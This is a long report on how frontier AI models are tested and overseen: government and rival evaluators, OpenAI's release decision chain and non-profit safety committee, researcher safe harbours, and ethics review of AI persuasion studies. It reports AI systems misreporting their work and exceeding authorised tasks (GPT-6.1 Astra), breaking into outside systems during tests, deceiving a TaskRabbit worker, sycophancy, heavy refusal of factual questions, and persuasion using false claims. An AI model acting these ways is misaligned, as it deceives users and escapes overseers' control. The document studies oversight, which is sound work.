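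These answers come from the companies themselves, and the terms could differ between evaluators. The answers are most useful where a company admits something unflattering. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that GPT-5 was in wide use inside the company before outside testing ended.

### Government testers at OpenAI

The two government institutes had more time and deeper access than most private evaluators, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work under voluntary agreements with both. In May 2025, UK AISI started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work was not tied to a single launch and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week, and OpenAI changed its safeguards between rounds of testing.

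OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections on request so the testers could examine the others separately. CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, first with early access and then in more depth on the released product. Both institutes found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it made fixes in response. According to the company, UK AISI believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

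This is good evidence that repeated testing can improve a product, but weaker evidence of independent oversight. Neither institute had a say in the release, and UK AISI tested in special configurations that OpenAI built. OpenAI also published the detailed account. UK AISI and NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, directed readers to the posts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike private evaluators, the institutes are government bodies that answer to ministers and officials, but the public still learned about the tests mainly from the companies being tested.

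### Rivals as testers

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The arrangement was attractive because a rival's staff know how to test a model rigorously but do not work for its developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models through the ordinary API, with some of the outer safety filters relaxed (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). Anthropic's staff could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and they left out o3-pro because it was incompatible with their tools. The companies exchanged results before publishing on August 27, to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

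Anthropic ran thousands of simulated conversations, in which one Claude model played the user and another scored the responses. It found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed their operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them. On questions designed to provoke factual errors, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept them from inventing facts but made them less useful.

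Neither set of results supports a ranking, and both companies warned against precise comparisons. A Claude model scored Anthropic's tests, usually without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used prompts that human testers had originally written to defeat OpenAI's own models, which may have made Claude look better by comparison.

The exercise was also limited as oversight. All the models tested were already on sale, so no release depended on the outcome, and GPT-5 was not yet available to test. Each company stood to gain commercially if its rival's models looked bad, but also had a reason to hold back, because the rival was about to publish findings about the company's own models. No third organisation supervised either side. The results are still valuable because each company published unfavourable findings about its own models as well as its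 competitor's. OpenAI said the tests had been fairly easy to run.

### Who should set the terms

The Frontier Model Forum, a body of frontier AI companies, makes the industry's case for leaving these choices to developers in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It recognises much the same kinds of outside work as OpenAI: confirming the developer's results, challenging them with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It argues that the right amount of testing depends on the model. A model far below any danger threshold may need only a targeted check of the developer's work, while one close to a threshold may justify independent tests as well.

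The Forum argues that developers should bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", because developers' own staff know the system best and few outside organisations can do work that is both rigorous and secure. It says evaluators should receive only the minimum information necessary, for security reasons. It also accepts that a company's own employees may carry out open-ended tests if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the other assessments.

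Critics object that this discretion undermines the independence it is supposed to serve. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a good relationship with a developer to get access to its next model, so even without being threatened, they may avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger that relationship. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) adds that refusing payment does not solve the problem, because the company controls the terms of evaluations it merely allows as well as those it pays for.

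Some evaluators also object to the timing of tests and want to run them during training instead. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Axios that release to the public was no longer the important barrier to harm (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). OpenAI's admission about GPT-5 supports this view, since a model in wide use inside a company can do damage there before outsiders finish testing it.

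The Forum is right that one fixed test would suit some models badly, and for gpt-oss, reviewing the experiment made more sense than repeating it. Expertise and security are reasons for a developer to help decide what outsiders examine, but they do not explain why its communications staff should approve what outsiders publish. SecureBio's rule against removing unfavourable findings separates these two kinds of influence.

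OpenAI's contract with METR still lacked that separation the following summer. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint, a helpful-only version and the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve its report (METR, 2026). Developers could also still refuse access altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI, which had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern within the British government and the institute.

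## Tests run by the laboratories and who can stop a release

When a developer doesn't give outsiders access to a model, only its own staff test the model for safety before release. Even when outsiders take part, the developer decides whether to release it, so a worrying result can stop a release only if someone inside the company has the authority to act on it and is willing to.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. These describe how each company plans to manage catastrophic risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such policies share, including conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. METR fairly describes the oversight provisions as intentions, since the companies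 wrote the policies themselves and can change them.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and had not been replaced by September 2026. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

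Staff first run automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, they have set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert red teaming. The preset scores don't bind the group, because it makes the kind of holistic judgement that METR had asked OpenAI to explain during the review of gpt-oss.

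If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, this time on its safeguards. The report lists the ways serious harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI asks it to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

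The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and chooses its chair. The chair settles any question the group has to decide. Leadership can also act without consulting the group. The group is therefore well placed to spot problems, but it is in a weak position to insist on anything because its members depend on the person they advise for their appointments.

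The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is above the chief executive. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

| Stage | Who acts | What they can do | What OpenAI undertakes to publish |
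|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI staff | Run tests and report results | Scope and results for major releases |
| Review | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards | Nothing specific |
| Decision | Chief executive or designee | Accept the remaining risk, approve or refuse release | Reasons for a major release |
| Oversight | Board and its safety committee | Demand information, reverse a decision | Nothing specific |

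OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes. Its commitment to publish covers only models it releases, so it can hold a model back without explaining why. An outsider who reads a system card learns what staff found and why leadership went ahead, but usually not whether the advisers disagreed.

Outsiders may not know which team did the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The framework does not specify which team must run the tests, so a reorganisation alone would not violate it.

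In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. For release decisions, it mostly refers readers to the older framework. It gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for EU purposes but does not state whether that board can stop a release. Material changes to the document go to the Irish board and the safety committee, and OpenAI promises to publish them within 30 days.

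Under the newer document, OpenAI "may" seek input from outsiders, whereas in the older one it commits to working with external evaluators when it judges that a model needs deeper testing and such evaluators are available. Critics who call the newer document a watered-down version are right about the procedures, but they overlook that it also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident.

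In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. The Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision on whether to release a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They judged whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. The trust could elect directors, but the policy gave it no veto over a particular release.

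Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gave committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council the job of approving a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous level of ability. The framework did not specify which committee would make the final decision.

Both companies have revised their documents since then, so these details may have changed. In the versions described here, neither company gave an outside body the power to block a release. Outsiders could learn which people or committees were supposed to review the evidence, but had to trust the company that they had done so and had asked hard questions.

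### GPT-6 Astra, delayed and then released

In August 2026, after in-house tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development in this situation until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But OpenAI had never written that standard, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, had already noted that the company had not worked out its response to Critical abilities.

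OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models, begun after one of OpenAI's tests led to a break-in at another company in July. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote new security rules during the pause, and some Astra training continued under them in August. Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt depends on whether rules written during the pause count as a specified standard, and only OpenAI judged that.

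On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier. The post gives test results in some detail but does not name the committee or person who weighed them. Only the later system card recorded that the Safety Advisory Group had given advice and that leadership had made the decision.

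OpenAI described the security work as very costly. The delay is good evidence that an in-house test can slow a company down, but weaker evidence that the written procedure works, because its most important part was missing when OpenAI needed it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved

Four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. OpenAI announced on September 28 that the model had failed to meet the company's standards for safety and alignment, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

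The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. The model had improved in other ways, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. A model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to push past a limit. Jain spoke of a trade-off in safety and alignment work, but the reports don't establish that the model's persistence and its tendency to exceed its authority had the same cause.

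These were failures of behaviour, whereas the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework measure ability. The two are connected because a model with High abilities needs safeguards against its own misconduct as well as against malicious users. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe partly because it follows instructions and shows little sign of deception, but that argument would have been harder to make for GPT-6.1 Astra.

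The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons. The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a flagship product.

Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not report which ones. The news reports give no scores or pass mark, and they don't reveal whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, whether the chief executive overruled anyone or whether the board committee was involved in the decision. Those details matter for judging the decision chain, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions.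 The case shows that OpenAI will drop a model that is both unsafe and unreliable, but not whether it would drop one that customers wanted and its safety staff distrusted.

On September 29, the day after the announcement, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training. They include thresholds that would block a model from proceeding if it too often recognised that it was being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in the guidelines. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI thus acknowledged that it could not yet make such a rigorous case for its models.

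OpenAI has also added checks that apply long before release. Since Astra, a model has had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, according to OpenAI. During training and testing, monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of an important security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This means people well below the chief executive can stop work on a model. OpenAI has not committed to publishing how often they do so.

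### The dispute over the non-profit

The board committee's authority has a legal basis outside the framework. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a business that the non-profit controlled. When it restructured in 2025, it first planned to remove the non-profit's oversight powers entirely. After negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the business instead became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and stayed under the non-profit's control (Delaware Public Media, *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the two offices would monitor OpenAI every quarter and sue if they had to.

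Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose September report was written by members of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, describes what the two officials obtained. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release. This power is clearer than the one in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI never updated to reflect it.

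In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for information had also delayed models in practice on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a company blog post, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

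After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, critics asked whether the committee was doing enough. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and let testing continue, and that nobody outside the company knows whether they told the committee. It doubts that OpenAI was considering only its mission at the time, as the agreements require.

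The critics also question whether the committee has the resources to supervise such complicated work. Its members serve part-time. The non-profit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and the critics found no public evidence of staff assigned to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grantmaking organisation. The committee may have help that has not been made public, but Taylor's testimony makes the critics' concern more reasonable.

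Their other complaint is about independence. Nine of the non-profit's ten directors also sit on the company's board, and Kolter is the only exception. The agreements required a second director who isn't on the company's board by late October 2026. In July, OpenAI appointed two new directors, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. By the critics' count, six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. If the committee tells the company to delay a profitable model, most of the people who would have to back that decision also have duties to the company.

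The critics rate OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. They rate it "potentially noncompliant" on putting the mission first in safety decisions and on giving the non-profit enough resources.

OpenAI has responded to this case only indirectly in its public statements. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it was reviewing the break-in with external advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) the same and promised a technical report, which OpenAI published in August. The company can also cite the training it paused and the costs it bore as signs that it did not put money first. These are serious answers to the charge that it carried on as usual, but they do not show what the committee knew before the break-in. OpenAI has also not said that the committee ordered the pauses.

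Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports his allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate supervision. Bonta is one of the two officials who negotiated the committee's powers, but his lawsuit relies on the state's unfair competition law. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

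OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing documents it already has. The critics want to see the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and the company's definition of a safety and security decision. Without that definition, outsiders can't tell whether the committee had to approve the test that led to the break-in or only the release of a finished model.

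### Staff who report problems

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows any employee to ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore find out that leadership had released a model against the group's recommendation, which might not appear in the public system card.

Employees can report suspected violations under a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating these reports and to taking corrective action when they are justified. The framework does not specify who investigates complaints about the chief executive, who makes the release decisions.

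Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promised a procedure for protecting them from retaliation and for sending complaints about the officer to a board member.

After the July break-in, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI. They demanded, among other things, that the company protect employees from retaliation if they report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The demand is not evidence that OpenAI had punished anyone. But the framework does not commit the company to publishing how many reports staff make or what happens to those reports, so outsiders have no regular way to find out whether the reporting channel works.

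## University researchers as testers, and ethics review

University researchers don't answer to a developer's chief executive, so they can look for problems that its staff missed or would rather not publicise. But few see a model before its release. A university committee called an ethics review board must approve their research on people before it starts, although at the University of Zurich the committee's opinion was only advisory.

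### How academics get access

Most academics have only public access, so they test models after release, either through an ordinary customer account or by downloading a model whose developer has published the weights. Stanford's HELM project tested models this way. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2024 most attempts by outside researchers to find flaws focused on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's models. Llama was popular because a researcher who had downloaded it had no account to lose. OpenAI's models had far more users, so their flaws were more urgent, but an outsider often couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

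Some companies run access programmes, which offer approved researchers free credits or deeper access to a model, normally only after its release. OpenAI, for example, has subsidised researchers' use of its models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies often failed to tell applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers had a strong impression that it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

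Researchers are more likely to see an unreleased model if a company contracts them as subject experts. The university groups that Google paid to test Gemini 1.5 Pro got early access this way. OpenAI has a Red Teaming Network of outsiders who look for new risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). But companies choose the experts and may control what they publish.

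Academics can also work with a government institute. A joint study with UK AISI could in principle give them early access, because the institute receives some unreleased models, but it need not. Researchers from the University of Oxford and UK AISI, several of whom worked at both, collaborated on *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), and UK AISI contributed funding and engineers. They tested commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, not unreleased checkpoints.

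Academics who sit on an evaluator body such as the AI Evaluator Forum have influence over the rules of testing but no right of access to models. It is unclear how often academics have gained early access through such bodies. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has more power over releases, but he holds it as a member of OpenAI's own non-profit board.

### The safe harbour proposal

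Researchers with public access also often have to break the company's rules to run a good safety test, because testing a model's safeguards means asking for things the company forbids. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited much of this work. A company could respond by suing the researcher or closing their account without explanation.

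Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. The one case they described was that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the proposal, who had helped to show that Midjourney had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

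The legal threat was less direct. Midjourney told users in its terms that if their deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Developers might also have been able to sue a tester under two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues took most of their examples of legal action from computer security and social media. The closest example in AI was OpenAI's argument, in its dispute with The New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

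Longpre and colleagues reported that this uncertainty led some researchers to choose less sensitive topics and others to share their findings only with close contacts. They acknowledged that this evidence came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with safety research. It therefore can't show how common the problem was, and it may understate it because it leaves out anyone who was frightened off altogether.

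Researchers asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its policy on reporting flaws. It would treat the tests as authorised, waive any terms of service that prohibited them, and confirm that the researcher had acted in good faith if someone else sued. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, offer an appeal against suspension, and restore wrongly closed accounts. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or using their data.

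Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who embarrassed either company would therefore depend on its goodwill. Longpre and colleagues instead wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court.

One objection is that attackers would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues replied that protection would depend on what people did, so an attacker who misused a flaw instead of reporting it would get none. This works better for protecting researchers from lawsuits than from account suspensions, because a court can judge conduct afterwards, while a company must decide whether to block suspicious requests as they arrive. For accounts, they suggested that universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance and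 take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already did something similar for research on Meta's social media data. But Longpre and colleagues recognised that a company could weaken such a scheme by choosing only a few partners and leaving out its critics.

The proposal also left researchers open to prosecution, because a company can promise not to sue them but only a government can protect them from criminal charges. Its safe harbours covered only models already released, so they would make testing safer for outside researchers but would not let them test any earlier.

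### What companies have granted

OpenAI made the first concession before the proposal was published, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft. The exact scope remained unclear. Cohere, another developer, allowed stress tests of its models but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

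More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea (Stanford HAI, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*). The letter did not bring rapid change. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre still accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed safety flaws (*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*).

Broader protection became available in January 2026, when HackerOne, a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page lists attempts to bypass a model's safety measures as a covered activity, which fills the main gap in the older security policies. CyberScoop reported that companies adopting the safe harbour promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if somebody else does.

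HackerOne's terms are close to the legal promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted. However, each company chooses whether to adopt the terms, so they don't protect someone who tests a model from a company that hasn't. A researcher still has to check each developer's policy before starting, and look separately for any promise about account bans.

### The case for outside evaluation

In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held an online workshop on outside testing. Many speakers wanted safe harbours, common terms and more standard methods. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results and make them hard to apply elsewhere. She argued that outsiders could be more independent and examine systems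 more deeply and broadly.

Other speakers described practical obstacles. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that people who test ordinary software know whom to tell about a flaw and when, but he had no such procedure for AI. A flaw in one developer's model may also affect every company that has built a product on that model. Deb Raji of the Mozilla Foundation said that auditors lacked protection from retaliation, and that the companies they audited faced little accountability afterwards. A safe harbour helps protect researchers from retaliation, but it doesn't oblige a company to fix what they find.

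Stanford HAI's account of the workshop also suggests that the case for new laws needs more evidence. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, said that real examples of research abandoned out of fear would be very helpful in making the argument. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that companies had no clear way to tell which outside evaluators to trust, and on what subjects.

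Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have since tried to develop a standard method. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish an audit, which mainly examines a system's results after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and can begin much earlier. In their method, an evaluator identifies who was responsible for each stage of the system's life, interviews those people, scores the work against a list of good practices, and writes a report with recommendations. The researchers tried this on a tool that labels business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts about the method.

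Kim and colleagues call the results early evidence that the method is usable and finds real problems. Neither pilot involved a frontier model, and a developer with secrets to protect may be less willing to let interviewers question its staff and see its records. The framework defines a third party as someone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which, read literally, could include another department of the same company. A report that uses the method should therefore state where its evaluators work.

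### What an ethics review board examines

An ethics review board examines the experiment rather than the AI model. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described the main questions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would first ask whether the risks exceed those of daily life. If the researchers want to skip consent, she would ask whether another method could answer their question and whether the knowledge justifies waiving consent. Participants should then learn as soon as possible what happened and why, and be able to withdraw their data. Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever runs it, such as a school's administrators.

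Ethics reviews of AI studies cover much the same points. A committee at Charles University in Prague reviewed a study of whether people can learn to recognise AI-written text. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports that the committee examined the aims, the procedures, the information given to participants and the protection of their rights. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), which presents software for online experiments with language models, advises that researchers who hide the use of a model must obtain explicit approval.

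A test that involves only a model usually falls outside ethics review, because there are no participants to protect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) gives this reason for not undergoing review. A university could require approval for a harmless survey about chatbots but not for an automated test of whether a model can help make a weapon. The test could be far more dangerous, but the danger comes from what the model might do or what someone might learn from the results.

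This boundary makes sense when a model only answers a closed set of questions, but less sense when it can act on the outside world. The TaskRabbit worker whom GPT-4 deceived in 2023 was not a research participant in the ordinary sense, and neither were the people AI agents acted against during one of UK AISI's cyber tests. Ethics boards could ask about such bystanders, but their members would need technical advice to judge whether a test environment is secure.

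### Persuasion with consent

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation. A computer randomly assigned each of them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

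The AI models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence. The models' advantage seemed to come from how much information they supplied. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

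Participants gave informed consent, but they did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers didn't ask them to guess, because most took part several times and the question might have influenced their later conversations. UK AISI's Research Assurance Board and an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute both approved the research. The paper gives the Oxford committee's reference number, so outsiders can ask about that specific decision.

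The review was not fully independent of the people it supervised. UK AISI funded the work, employed several authors and had its own board assess it. The Oxford committee was a useful second check, although the lead author also belonged to the university. *Naked aggression*, an earlier study of portfolio managers, reports that the departmental ethics committee at Oxford's business school answers to a committee for the social sciences and humanities, which answers to a central university committee. A similar structure at the Oxford Internet Institute would let more senior reviewers question a department's decision.

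Although participants had consented, some may have changed their views because of false information. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing a partner's false claims. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had also disappeared. The AI models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, leaving a small but lasting change in people's political opinions.

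Outsiders can reproduce the statistics from published data and code, but they can read only 24 example conversations. UK AISI does not allow its researchers to share the others because many contain personal information and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Both reasons are sensible, but the restriction prevents outsiders from checking how the models treated most of the participants.

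### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran a very different persuasion study between November 2024 and March 2025. They used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The community had 3.8 million members, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Neither its members nor its moderators knew about the experiment.

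Some of the AI-run accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers used another model to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, in order to tailor the replies to each person. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the instructions to the model falsely stated that these users had given informed consent. The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful. They found that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did.

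Before the study, the researchers consulted the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, which considered it alongside three other planned studies in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee recommended that the researchers justify their method better, tell participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. The researchers broke Reddit's rules anyway and later cited the committee's approval in their defence, but the university described the committee's opinion as a recommendation with no legal force.

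After the review, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back for approval, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. The moderators raised the same concern in their public statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Personalisation required profiling people who did not know they were in a study, so the change affected one of the main things an ethics committee has to assess. Even a binding decision would have offered little protection if nobody checked whether the researchers kept to the plan.

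When the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication, saying that the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Others thought it had damaged a community whose members need to trust that they are debating with real people.

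Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers at first defended breaking the rules because the subject was important, but later apologised and decided not to publish. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier decision to issue a warning. If ethics review does not continue when researchers change jobs, a study can end up with no institution supervising it.

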